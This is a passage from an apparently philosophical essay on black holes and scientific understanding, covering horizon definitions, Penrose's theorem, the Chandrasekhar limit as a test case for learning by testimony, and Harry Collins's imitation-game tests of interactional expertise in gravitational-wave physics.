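Prasad and colleagues found no echo, and conclude that any such surface reflects less than 0.4 per cent of the energy. Like Lu's team, they treat the falling black hole as a point, and they also assume the surface reflects all frequencies equally. Their result rules out a mirror-like surface but not one that absorbs nearly all the energy. They expect future detectors to lower the limit to about one part in 100,000, though no detector can lower it to zero.

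### What would it take to establish a horizon?

An event horizon is strictly defined as the boundary of the region from which no signal will ever get far away. Because this definition refers to the entire future, no one could finish checking that it is met, even with better detectors.

Suppose a thin shell of matter with the same mass as Sagittarius A* falls into the black hole next year. The horizon's radius will then double, from 12.7 to 25.4 million kilometres. Shortly before the shell arrives, a flash of light sets off outwards from just beyond the present radius. It climbs so slowly that the shell passes it while it is still within 25.4 million kilometres, and it never gets out. The flash therefore started inside the event horizon, even though nothing at its starting point was unusual at the time. An astronomer would need to know everything that will ever fall in to say exactly where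 the horizon is today.

Some physicists prefer a definition that refers only to the present. If a closed surface gives off a flash of light everywhere at once, the light that heads outwards normally spreads over a growing area. If gravity is strong enough, even the outgoing light covers a shrinking area, and physicists call the surface trapped. The outer edge of the region that contains such surfaces is the apparent horizon. People who simulate mergers use it because they can find it at each step without simulating the whole future. However, its location can depend on how an observer divides spacetime into moments. It is also no easier to see from a distance, because in general relativity with ordinary matter it never lies outside the event horizon.

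Whether black holes exist can depend on how we define them. If a black hole eventually evaporates and releases everything that fell in, it never had an event horizon in the strict sense. Hawking suggested in 2014 that there may be only apparent horizons.

Astronomers often use an even looser definition, in which a black hole is a dark, compact object that is too heavy to be a neutron star and shows no sign of a surface. The remnant of GW250114 easily meets this definition, but a boson star might too, depending on what counts as a sign of a surface. The philosopher Erik Curiel asked physicists in several fields what they meant by a black hole and concluded that the variety of definitions was useful as long as people said which one they were using.

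For a black hole that has settled down and will swallow nothing more, the event horizon and the apparent horizon coincide. Abac and colleagues compared black holes that were still far apart with a remnant that had stopped vibrating, so they largely did not have to specify which horizon they meant. The strict definition is also less of an obstacle to understanding than to proof. An astronomer can explain why light does not get out, and what would change if a shell fell in, without being certain about the whole future.

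### Penrose's theorem

Roger Penrose received half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, largely for a theorem he published in 1965. Genzel and Ghez shared the other half. Oppenheimer and Snyder had modelled the collapse of a perfectly round ball of matter. Real stars are lumpy and rotate, so many physicists suspected that the singularity resulted from the model's perfect symmetry, and that the matter in a real star would miss the centre and fly out again.

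Penrose needed no symmetry. He assumed:

- that gravity always focuses light, which holds in general relativity if energy is never negative;
- that a trapped surface has formed;
- that space is infinite, and that its state at one moment determines everything that happens afterwards.

It follows that at least one path of light cannot continue beyond a finite distance. Suppose instead that every path could go on for ever. Light leaving the trapped surface is already converging, and gravity focuses it further, so neighbouring rays would cross within a finite distance. The boundary of everything the surface can influence would then close up and have a finite size. But the third premise requires that boundary to match an infinite space point for point, which is impossible. Some path must therefore stop before the rays can cross.

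This conclusion is much weaker than the one people usually draw from the theorem. Penrose did not prove that matter reaches infinite density, that everything that falls in is destroyed, or that an event horizon hides the place where the path ends. The last is a separate, unproved conjecture. He also did not show what the end looks like. In the simplest solution of Einstein's equations for a spinning black hole, the singularity is a ring that a traveller could avoid, but most physicists think this part of the solution is unstable and that real interiors are different. Quantum effects can break the first premise, so the theorem might not apply to the last stage of a real collapse.

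### A minute inside Sagittarius A*

The simplest case is a black hole that does not spin. Inside its horizon, moving towards the centre is as unavoidable as moving into the future. The longest time that a traveller can have between the horizon and the singularity, by their own watch, is

τ = πGM/c³.

For a black hole of 4.3 million solar masses, GM/c³ is 21.2 seconds, so the maximum time τ is about 66 seconds. A traveller who had fallen freely from far away would have only about 28 seconds. Firing a rocket in the right way could add some time, but not past the maximum.

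Gravity pulls harder on the traveller's feet than on their head, because the feet are closer to the centre. Over a height L, the difference in acceleration is 2GML/r³. At the horizon, where r = 2GM/c², this becomes

L / [4(GM/c³)²] = 2 / (4 × 21.2²) ≈ 0.001 m/s²

for L = 2 metres. That is about a nine-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, and the traveller would not notice it. Someone who understands the formula can see that a lighter black hole is more dangerous, since the stretching at the horizon grows as the mass falls. For 62.7 Suns, the mass of GW250114's remnant, it would be about five million m/s², and the traveller would be torn apart before reaching the horizon. At Sagittarius A*, a traveller falling from far away would feel a stretch as strong as the Earth's gravity only in the last third of a second.

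According to general relativity, a traveller could cross the event horizon of Sagittarius A* without noticing. To know that they had crossed it, they would need to know the black hole's mass and their distance from it, and then do the same calculation as an astronomer on Earth. Because first-hand experience alone would not reveal the horizon, black holes are a poorer test of what experience adds to understanding than colour, which has a look that sighted people know.

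The traveller could still learn things inside the horizon, because light from outside would keep arriving. They could receive messages from colleagues but not reply. A group that fell in together could make measurements and discuss them for perhaps a minute. The traveller might also find that the theory was wrong. In 2012 a group of physicists argued that quantum mechanics may require a "firewall", a wall of high-energy particles, at the horizon of an old black hole. If they are right, the traveller would notice the horizon and die there.

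### Evidence for what happens inside

No one outside will ever receive the travellers' results, but *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (Evans and Thébault, 2020) rejects the general idea that claims about inaccessible phenomena can have no support. It divides unobservable phenomena into those that people can manipulate, such as electron spin; those that nobody can manipulate but that send out signals, such as black hole mergers; and those that are inaccessible. Some of these, such as Hawking radiation and the light produced in the Sun's core, are inaccessible only in practice, while physics behind an event horizon is inaccessible in principle.

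Evans and Thébault argue that knowledge is limited by whether scientists can answer reasonable doubts, which doesn't depend on access to the thing itself. Geophysicists learn about the Earth's core by squeezing and heating iron in a laboratory. Someone might doubt that iron in the core behaves the same way. Replying that samples of the same substance always behave alike wouldn't help, because that is what the person doubts. But geophysicists can appeal to a different kind of regularity, such as the fact that distant things have repeatedly turned out to follow the same laws as nearby ones. Evans and Thébault call this inductive triangulation.

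Evans and Thébault's most ambitious example is Hawking radiation. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot travel upstream, so the place where the flow reaches that speed acts as a horizon for sound. Experimenters can look for an equivalent of Hawking radiation there. Critics object that the results are evidence about black holes only if one already assumes that fluids and black holes are alike in the relevant way. Evans and Thébault reply that similar results from several very different materials, together with theoretical reasons to expect the effect not to depend on the material, could support that assumption without circular reasoning.

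Evans and Thébault don't apply their method to the interior of a black hole, and their examples are easier to investigate. Physicists can observe the Sun's core with neutrinos instead of light. They can also use a detector to take measurements beyond a sound horizon in a fluid, but the fluid doesn't obey Einstein's equations, so these measurements cannot show whether matter inside a black hole reaches a singularity.

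Even so, a similar argument is reasonable for much of the interior. The ringdown of GW250114 came from a region where the stretching was more than a billion times stronger than at the horizon of Sagittarius A*. It agreed with general relativity, although the frequency of its second tone tested the theory fairly loosely, to within about 30 per cent. A traveller who fell into Sagittarius A* would meet stretching that strong only in about the last thousandth of a second. If the laws of gravity depend on local conditions, physicists have already tested them, outside other black holes, under more extreme conditions than the traveller would meet during almost all of the fall.

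The weak point in this inference is the assumption that a horizon is an ordinary place. Physicists who take firewalls seriously deny this, and no measurement from outside can directly show that they are wrong. But they have to explain why the laws should change there, and other physicists can examine that explanation. Their doubt is therefore about physics, unlike that of someone who refuses to infer anything about what they cannot see. Cosmologists make a similar inference when they assume that stars whose light has not yet reached us resemble the stars we can see.

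### Does understanding need a true theory?

The argument fails for the last moment of the fall. General relativity predicts infinite curvature at the singularity, and most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there and that a quantum theory of gravity should replace it. The standard account of how the fall ends is therefore probably false, but no quantum theory of gravity has yet passed a test.

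Many philosophers hold that a person cannot understand something through falsehoods. Kvanvig, for example, thinks that the central claims have to be true, although he allows mistakes in peripheral ones. The usual reason is that a person with a neat but false explanation only seems to understand. Someone who explains illness by the positions of the planets may see many connections that don't exist.

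Catherine Elgin thinks this demand would rule out much of science. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that do not attract one another, and no real gas is like that. Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods", because leaving out the molecules' size and attraction makes it easier to see what the pressure mainly depends on. She also points out that Copernicus understood the planets better than his predecessors, although he wrongly thought their orbits were built from circles.

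Henk de Regt emphasizes skill. He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory intelligible to them, which roughly means that they can see what the theory implies in a given situation without doing the full calculation. The theory has to be consistent and fit the observations, but it need not be true, so people can still use Newton's theory of gravity to understand the tides.

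Black hole physics has a good example of a useful falsehood. In the 1980s Kip Thorne and others showed that, for many purposes, physicists can treat the horizon as a membrane that conducts electricity and has a definite resistance. There is no membrane, and a traveller would pass straight through the horizon. But the picture gives the right answers about electric and magnetic fields outside, and it helps physicists see how a spinning black hole could power a jet of gas. Someone who insists that understanding requires truth can reply that physicists understand a true claim, that the outside behaves as if there were a membrane. The two sides would then agree about what the physicist can do and disagree mainly about how to describe it.

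At the singularity, the more permissive views do not help much either. Treating molecules as points is a good idealisation because physicists can compare it with real gases and know when it fails, for instance at high pressure. Nobody can compare the singularity with what really happens, so we cannot tell whether it is a helpful simplification or a mistake. De Regt's account also requires a fit with observations, and there are none. Physicists can use general relativity to explain why the traveller has at most 66 seconds, and why twice the mass would double that time and cut the stretching at the horizon to a quarter, but they have no comparable explanation of what happens at the end of that time.

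## The student who is told why stars collapse: whether understanding can be passed on

Almost everyone who knows how black holes form learnt it from a teacher, a book or a film, without measuring an orbit or a gravitational wave. The specialists at LIGO also take one another's word for much of what they know, but each is an expert on some part of the experiment. A student in a first astronomy course has only the lecturer's word. Most philosophers agree that this can give the student knowledge, but many doubt that it can give understanding. The collapse of white dwarfs is a good test case, because the explanation takes half a page and it is easy to check who has followed it.

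### Why a heavy white dwarf collapses

A white dwarf, the dense remains of a star like the Sun, is supported by its electrons rather than by heat from fusion. Quantum mechanics does not let two electrons occupy the same state, so each needs its own space, and the smaller the space, the faster the electron has to move. This motion pushes outwards even when the star is cold.

A rough calculation, which ignores factors such as 2 and π, shows how far the push can go. Suppose the star has N electrons and N protons, each proton with mass m, in a ball of radius R. Each electron then has a space about R/N^(1/3) wide, which gives it a momentum of about

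p ≈ ħN^(1/3)/R,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A slow electron of mass mₑ has an energy of p²/2mₑ, which grows as 1/R² when the star shrinks. The energy that gravity releases is about GNm²/R for each proton, which grows only as 1/R. Halving the radius therefore doubles what gravity releases but quadruples what the electrons need. At some point the star cannot afford to shrink further, and it settles at

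R ≈ ħ²/(G mₑ m² N^(1/3)).

For the mass of the Sun this is about 6,000 kilometres. Adding mass makes N larger and the star smaller, so the electrons have to move faster, but they cannot go faster than light. Close to that speed an electron's energy is pc instead of p²/2mₑ, and it grows only as 1/R, just like the energy from gravity. The total for each electron and its proton is then

E ≈ ħcN^(1/3)/R − GNm²/R = [ħcN^(1/3) − GNm²]/R.

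Changing R no longer affects which term is larger. If the bracket is positive, the star expands until its electrons are slow again and it finds a stable size. If the bracket is negative, the star always loses energy by shrinking, so no radius is stable. The bracket is zero when

N = (ħc/Gm²)^(3/2) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁷,

which is about 1.9 Suns' worth of protons. The Indian physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar did the careful version in the early 1930s, and with modern figures for what white dwarfs contain it gives about 1.4 Suns. In practice, a white dwarf that gains mass from a companion star usually explodes just before it gets there. But the iron core of a massive star depends on its electrons in the same way, and when it grows too heavy it does collapse, into a neutron star or a black hole.

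### Three students

Ada, Ben and Cleo have all been to the lecture. Ada remembers that a white dwarf above 1.4 solar masses cannot hold itself up. Ben also remembers the reason, which he gives as "the electrons are moving at nearly the speed of light, so their pressure can't keep up with gravity". Cleo can use the reason to work things out.

The difference between Ben and Cleo shows when someone asks what would happen if electrons were twice as heavy. Ben might guess, sensibly but wrongly, that heavier electrons are harder to speed up, so the star could carry more mass before it collapsed. Cleo notices that mₑ appears in the formula for the radius but not in the one for the limit, so white dwarfs would be half as wide and the limit would stay the same. Heavier electrons stay slow for longer, but the star shrinks until they are fast, and from then on their mass makes no difference.

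Cleo can also work out what a star supported by neutrons would be like. Neutrons obey the same rule as electrons but are about 1,800 times heavier, so the star should be kilometres across instead of thousands of kilometres, with a mass limit similar to a white dwarf's. Neutron stars are roughly like this, although nuclear forces and general relativity change the figures.

Ben resembles Alice, a character in Morita (2024), *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. Alice reads in a chemistry textbook, which she has good reason to trust, that ammonia molecules have a positive and a negative side because they are shaped like a pyramid. She now knows that the shape is the cause. But if she then learns that water molecules are bent, she may be unable to work out that they also have a positive and a negative side.

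Another philosopher, Xingming Hu, argues that anyone who knows a cause can already answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. Ben, for example, can say that the star would not have collapsed if the electrons had been slow. Morita replies that this answer comes from knowing what "cause" means. Ben could give it even if he knew nothing about stars, so the question about heavier electrons is a better test.

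### How being told something gives knowledge

Ada has no evidence about white dwarfs except what the lecturer said, yet most people would say she knows the limit. There are two classic explanations of why. David Hume argued in 1748 that a report deserves belief only because experience has shown that reports of that kind are usually true. He thought an Indian prince who had never seen ice reasoned well when he refused to believe the first reports of frost. They went beyond anything the prince had experienced, so he needed very strong testimony to accept them.

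Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people naturally tell the truth and believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to believe it until they have a reason for doubt. He pointed out that small children believe almost everything they are told. If trust came from experience, as Hume thought, children should be the least trusting of all.

Ada can satisfy both of them, since she has reason to think that university lecturers know their subject and no reason to doubt this one. Modern versions of the two views differ mainly in how alert she has to be. Robert Audi compares a listener's background beliefs to a trap door that stays open unless something suspicious triggers it, while Elizabeth Fricker wants the listener to keep assessing the speaker throughout. Some alertness seems necessary. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Bill, who is so infatuated with his neighbour that he would believe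 her whatever the evidence. When she tells him that she saw a whale, he therefore does not know that she saw one, even though she did and is an honest and careful observer.

All these requirements concern the speaker. Ada has to know what the words mean and judge whether the lecturer is reliable, but she does not have to know how the electrons' speed affects the star.

### Why telling might not be enough

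Many philosophers think that is why telling cannot produce understanding. Linda Zagzebski writes that "the person's own mind has to do the 'work' of understanding", and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which it happens. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of Plato, drew a comparison with a schoolboy who knows on good authority that some lines of algebra prove a theorem but does not see how they do it.

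Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, gives an example from her student days. She listened carefully to lectures on a difficult theory of the mind, trusted the professor completely and believed everything he said. She understood the theory only after she had gone home and drawn several diagrams. Such students are common, so she thinks it is obviously false that believing everything an expert says about a subject is enough to understand it.

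Denying that understanding can be passed on by telling is awkward for anyone who agrees with Aristotle that understanding is knowledge of causes, as Greco (2018) notes in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*. If people can pass on other knowledge by telling, it is unclear why they could not pass on this kind. In *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, Malfatti (2020) identifies three arguments that they cannot, based on the effort that understanding takes, the nature of trust and the need to grasp connections for oneself. She thinks all three can be resisted.

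### Effort and achievement

Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement in a strong sense, because it involves overcoming a serious obstacle or using considerable ability. Much knowledge requires neither. A tourist called Jenny asks a passer-by in Chicago for directions to the Sears Tower and learns the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Ada's knowledge of the limit is like Jenny's.

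But people also come to understand many things without effort. In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) recalls waiting on a London platform for an Underground train to King's Cross when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it. Everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late. Someone who asks why a dish is so spicy and hears that the cook put in jalapeños also understands why. In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Kenneth Boyd gives the example of a beginner at the early video game Pong, who understands how to play after hearing "move the paddle to hit the square".

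One could object that this is hardly understanding, since the diner may have no idea how jalapeños make food hot. Grimm answers that passing on a little understanding is still passing on understanding, just as passing on a mild case of flu is still passing on the flu. The people on the platform could at least rule out a strike or a broken signal, and find out more if they wanted to.

By this standard Ben understands a little, since he can rule out cooling, for example, as the cause of the star's collapse. But the people on the platform already knew how a sick passenger can hold up a train, so the announcement gave them the only piece they lacked. Ben does not know how a star could be weakened by fast electrons, so he is closer to the boy who heard that faulty wiring burnt his house down.

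Boyd has a better example for this case, in which understanding comes easily only to a particular listener. A boxer with years of experience against right-handed opponents may need only one sentence to understand how to beat a left-hander, while a beginner would have to practise. Similarly, a physicist who had never thought about white dwarfs might need only to hear that the energy of very fast electrons grows as 1/R. She would see at once that the star's size no longer matters, and could answer the question about heavier electrons as well as Cleo does.

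Pritchard can accept that this is an achievement. He counts a long putt by Tiger Woods as one, even though Woods finds it easy. The physicist's case is similar because she did the hard work years ago. So the argument from achievement does not show that one person cannot give another understanding by telling, though it does suggest that the physicist had nearly all of the understanding before anyone spoke.

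Grimm accepts this but says it is equally true of knowledge. Telling someone that phonemes can take variant allophones gives them no knowledge unless they already know some linguistics. He compares this to giving someone a corkscrew, either whole or in parts. In his view the listener always has some assembling to do, although philosophers have tended to think that knowledge arrives whole and understanding in parts. He is right, but how much assembling is needed varies a lot. Ada can manage with the vague idea that a white dwarf is some sort of star, while Ben cannot get much further without knowing how energy depends on speed.

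### Handing over an ability

Alison Hills bases her doubts on the abilities in her list, which separate Ben from Cleo. Hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from an explanation. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates the same worry with a footballer who understands and believes all the good advice he is given about penalty kicks but still cannot score without leaving the bench to practise.

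Hazlett makes two replies in *Understanding and Testimony*. One is that the abilities are results of understanding, not parts of it. A person can give a good explanation of climate change because they understand it. But if the abilities normally result from understanding, Ben's failure to answer the question about electrons is still evidence that he lacks it.

The other reply is that people sometimes gain an ability just by being told. The chef Jacques Pépin explains that meat is rare if it feels as firm as the muscle under your thumb when the thumb touches the index finger, and medium rare if it feels as firm as that muscle when the thumb touches the index and middle fingers together. Someone who hears this can test a steak correctly the first time.

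Suppose the lecturer tells Ben that heavier electrons would leave the limit unchanged. He can now answer that question, but he will be stuck again if someone asks about protons twice as heavy, which would cut the limit to a quarter of its value. The lecturer could tell him that as well, and then someone could ask about stronger gravity or a star made of iron. No list of answers would give Ben Cleo's understanding, because someone could always ask a question the list doesn't cover.

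The lecturer could instead tell Ben to write down how each energy depends on the radius, set the two equal and see which constants are left. This one instruction covers all the questions. If he is comfortable with algebra, it may work as quickly as Pépin's test. If he isn't, he will have to practise, like the footballer. So whether being told something can give a listener the ability to handle changed cases depends on which abilities the listener already has.

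### What trust can supply

Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* (2025) argues that one kind of trust can help people understand things. It accepts that people who trust others often give up working something out for themselves, as a patient seems to do when taking a doctor's word that vaccines are safe. But to understand something, people usually need a theory or model that someone else designed. They can trust its designer by taking it seriously as a tool for thinking, without believing that every part of it is true. Ben can trust the lecturer in this way by trying out the two energies before he is convinced that they explain anything.

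Hazlett defends a stronger claim, that understanding itself can rest on someone's word. He gives three signs that a person's view rests on testimony. The person would give it up if the speaker turned out to be unreliable, can refer anyone who asks for the evidence to the speaker, and can blame the speaker if the view is wrong. Hazlett thinks all three sometimes apply to people who understand something because someone explained it to them.

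They clearly apply to Ada and Ben. If the lecturer turned out to be an impostor, both would have to stop relying on what they had heard. Cleo would lose less, because she could still show that a limit exists and that the mass of the electron does not affect it, as long as she trusted the physics she had learnt elsewhere. But she would have to look up the figure of 1.4, since her rough calculation gives 1.9. She has also never measured ħ or G or seen a white dwarf. So her understanding rests partly on testimony, as Hazlett says it can, but she needs the lecturer's word least for the connections she grasps best.

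### Teachers who do not understand

Malfatti argues that a listener can gain understanding from a speaker who lacks it. She imagines Lilith, a science teacher who denies that people are changing the climate but thinks it her duty to teach what most scientists accept. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, follows their reasoning and explains it well. Malfatti distinguishes between understanding a theory, which does not require believing it, and using the theory to understand the world. A teacher who only understands the theory can help students use it to understand the world, so testimony can generate understanding as well as transmit it.

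In 1935 Arthur Eddington, the best-known astrophysicist in Britain, explained to the Royal Astronomical Society what Chandrasekhar's calculation about white dwarfs implied. A heavy star would go on shrinking until its gravity was strong enough to hold in its own light. Eddington found this so absurd that he concluded that the formula for fast electrons must be wrong. He had described how a star becomes a black hole while arguing that this could not happen, and a listener who ignored his conclusion could have learnt the process from him.

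Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, instead distinguishes transmission, which gives second-hand knowledge, from propagation, a method of teaching that gives first-hand knowledge. Ada learned the limit by transmission. If the lecturer leads Cleo through the derivation and Cleo sees for herself why the radius drops out, the teaching is closer to propagation, even though every step came from the lecturer.

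### What the listener has to do

Suppose Ben goes home, writes out the two energies and discovers that the electron's mass cancels. Zagzebski and Boyd could agree that he now understands why heavy white dwarfs collapse, that the lecture helped and that he had to do something himself. They would still disagree about whether the lecturer had passed understanding on to him, but mostly because they mean different things by "passing on". *Transmitting Understanding* (Walters, 2025) suggests that the process has three stages and that philosophers' conflicting intuitions come from different stages.

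What the listener has to do matters more, because it determines whether someone can understand a subject they have only heard or read about. In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti (2019) offers an account that does not depend on abilities, in which understanding a fact means fitting it in with one's other beliefs. This can go wrong in three ways. The fact may be surprising, because nothing the person believes would have led them to expect it. It may contradict something they believe. Or it may be unconnected to their other beliefs, so that they cannot use it to work anything out.

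Ada's fact is unconnected to the rest of what she knows. It may also puzzle her if she believes that anything pushes back harder the more it is squeezed. The derivation removes the conflict, and she can keep that belief, because the electrons in a collapsing star do push back harder as they are squeezed. But gravity grows just as fast, and in a star above the limit it was stronger to begin with.

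Ben has a different problem. He has the right cause but connects it with the wrong thing, because he thinks of the speed of light as a threshold that heavier electrons would take longer to reach. Hearing the correct explanation again might not help, because he could repeat it without noticing his mistake. Gordon points out that questions can do things that assertions cannot, and Hazlett notes that explaining is often a conversation in which either side can ask questions. If the lecturer asks Ben about heavier electrons, his wrong answer will show that he has missed that the star keeps shrinking until they are moving fast.

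## The sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist

A lecturer who questions Ben for ten minutes can correct one mistake, whereas gravitational-wave physicists corrected Harry Collins for decades. Collins, the Cardiff University sociologist who had studied the dispute over Weber's bars, never learnt to do their calculations or build their detectors. Yet when he answered written questions about their field, physicists could not tell his answers from a colleague's. His case helps to show how much a person can come to understand through conversation, without the algebra that Cleo relied on.

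Collins began with eight interviews in 1972 and did another 14 a few years later. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop in the field, and he says he spent more time with these physicists than with other sociologists. He argued about physics with them over lunch, and once they took up a suggestion of his. "I can talk it, but I can't do it," he says in Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*.

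### Talking and doing

Collins calls what he acquired interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialist field gained by talking with its practitioners, without the ability to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do that work, such as calculating, building instruments or writing the field's papers, and people who have it normally have interactional expertise too. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) accept in *Virtual diversity* that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. For example, the manager of a large experiment may never touch the equipment but still contributes to the result by deciding what others should do.

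Interactional expertise is supposed to be more than a good vocabulary. Much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not put into words. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded from published instructions without also spending time with people who had built one. He thinks conversation among experts also carries some of this knowledge, in what they take for granted and leave unsaid. A newcomer who talks with them for long enough can therefore come to understand their practical work, though not to do it.

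His main argument for this comes from the division of labour. LIGO's specialists cannot do one another's jobs, but they have to understand them well enough to work together, and they learn most of what they need by talking. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) concludes that each specialist knows most of the field in the way he knows all of it, through talk. This is a good argument that talk can convey a great deal. But the specialists' scientific training helps them follow what their colleagues tell them, so their case does not show that someone without such training could learn as much.

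Collins once changed a physicist's mind about a practical matter. On a visit to TAMA, a detector in Tokyo, he heard that many people blamed its unexplained noise on stray light bouncing off the inside of the beam tube. His host said this was wrong, because shaking the tube did not affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the stray-light explanation and gave it up. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself. Collins and Evans (2016) argue in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that this makes no difference, since Sanders certainly had not shaken it and understood the point just as well.

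Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans also put forward a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, someone who has only talked to practitioners can, in principle, become so fluent that no test using language alone could tell them apart from practitioners. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, admit that this is hard to prove or disprove. Someone may fail such a test because they haven't talked to practitioners for long enough, or pass it because they learnt partly by watching them.

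### Seven questions

The test Collins took is based on a parlour game in which a man and a woman answer written questions and one pretends to be the other. Alan Turing adapted this imitation game in 1950 to ask whether a machine could think. In Collins's version, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and another physicist each answered them by email. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins, and tried to identify the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

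The two votes for Collins mean little, because two people guessing at random would both choose him one time in four. None of the nine identified the physicist, which is more impressive, but nine is a small panel. Even if 28 per cent of the field could have told the answers apart, a panel of nine would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including nobody who could. The test also compared Collins with only one physicist, who may have written unusually good or bad answers.

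Collins and his colleagues set the rules, some of which helped him. They banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the content. Hiding the style and banning personal questions were reasonable, because the test was meant to measure what Collins understood and not how well he could act, but the ban on mathematics is harder to defend.

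*Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when they referee papers, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. Banning mathematics makes sense in a test of fluency, but it means that passing cannot show that a person understands the field as well as someone who can calculate.

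### Eight more questions

By 2015 Collins was going to only about one meeting a year, and he took a second test to find out how much he had forgotten. A physics professor at his own university wrote eight new questions. Collins answered them, along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers received the 72 answers in random order and gave each one from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each person could score at most 32.

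| Who answered | Marked by four specialists | Marked by two informed social scientists | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists (average) | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Three other astrophysicists (average) | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two informed social scientists (average) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists gave Collins an average of just over 3 points an answer, where 3 meant "understands". The other astrophysicists averaged 2.4, not far above "unconvincing", although they were presumably much better at calculating. One of them had relied on seminars, papers he had read for committees and semi-popular articles. For these questions, years of conversation with gravitational-wave physicists were more useful than professional training in a neighbouring field.

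This counts somewhat against another claim in the Physics World review, that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. But a referee may need to check a derivation, which none of the eight questions required.

The right-hand column is also evidence that Collins understood the subject, because he had to recognise good answers as well as write them. He scored the specialists ten points higher than the other astrophysicists, while the social scientists who did not know the field gave every group about the same mark. He marked the answers four months after writing his own and recognised only two of them, but he gave himself the highest score, presumably because he still believed what he had written.

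The second test was also small, and only one person in it had learnt the field by talking. Two physicists from another university later marked the answers and disagreed. One gave everyone between 17 and 19, while the other gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, a much wider gap than the specialists had seen. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that style had something to do with it. The disagreement is hard to interpret because neither marker worked on gravitational waves.

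### Does understanding need a body?

The idea of interactional expertise grew out of an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed in 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent, because people come to understand the world by acting in it. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, but had become completely fluent by talking with the people who looked after her. Collins sided with Lenat on the need for a body, but still thought that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody knew how to bring one up as a member of a society.

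Collins's answer to Dreyfus is that a community needs bodies and practical experience to develop its language, but an individual can learn the language without sharing that experience. English has the word "chair" because most of its speakers have knees that bend so they can sit. A community that never sat would have no such word, but a person who cannot sit can learn what a chair is from people who can. Similarly, someone who has never held a racket can learn to talk about tennis as players do, but only if there are players to learn from.

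Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins misunderstood what it is to have a body. Evan Selinger, a philosopher, pointed out that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, for example, and that she could build on what it taught her. He challenged Collins to show how something with no body at all could learn any language. In a joint exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Collins conceded that his evidence proved less than he had thought. But he said that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body, and that it would be more useful to study how the ability to join a community declines as the body does less. Dreyfus thought that both men had a point but that Collins still missed the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

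According to Collins, this view committed Dreyfus to saying that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level, and that gravitational-wave physics must be peculiar if Collins could pass as one of its experts. The first claim seems wrong, but the second has some merit. Nobody can feel a gravitational wave, and the test questions were mostly about why physicists do things a certain way, not how it feels to align a mirror. Physics may be one of the easier subjects to learn by talking. Collins and Evans have tried harder cases, including tests in which blind people answer as if they could see.

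Collins has since changed his mind about what Madeleine's case shows. He once claimed that a talking lion cub would learn about chairs if it grew up among people. In 2020 he pointed out that cats and dogs do grow up among people and never learn to speak. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies. Her case still suggests that a person can understand activities they have never taken part in, but it no longer shows that a computer could do the same.

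Other critics, Ribeiro and Lima, object that Collins did not learn from talk alone, since he visited the laboratories. Collins and Evans reply that a visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of unfamiliar graphs, and can't learn from these how the detector works. They say the visits mattered because they brought Collins close to people he needed to talk to. This is plausible, but Collins can't show that he would have learnt as much without ever seeing a detector.

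If Collins is right, a person can share in a community's practical experience through its language, but only if someone in the community has had that experience. Many physicists have worked with lasers and noisy data and can pass on some of what they learnt by talking about it, but astrophysicists cannot pass on what it is like to be at a black hole, because nobody has been to one.

### A mistake about wind

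One question in the 2015 test was why a planned detector, the Einstein Telescope, should be underground. Collins knew that nearby masses pull on a detector's mirrors, and that changes in this pull, which physicists call gravity gradients, can hide a signal. He believed these changes came mostly from wind, which alters the density of the air, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough to reduce them. The physicists gave a different answer, and when he marked the test, he thought they were wrong.

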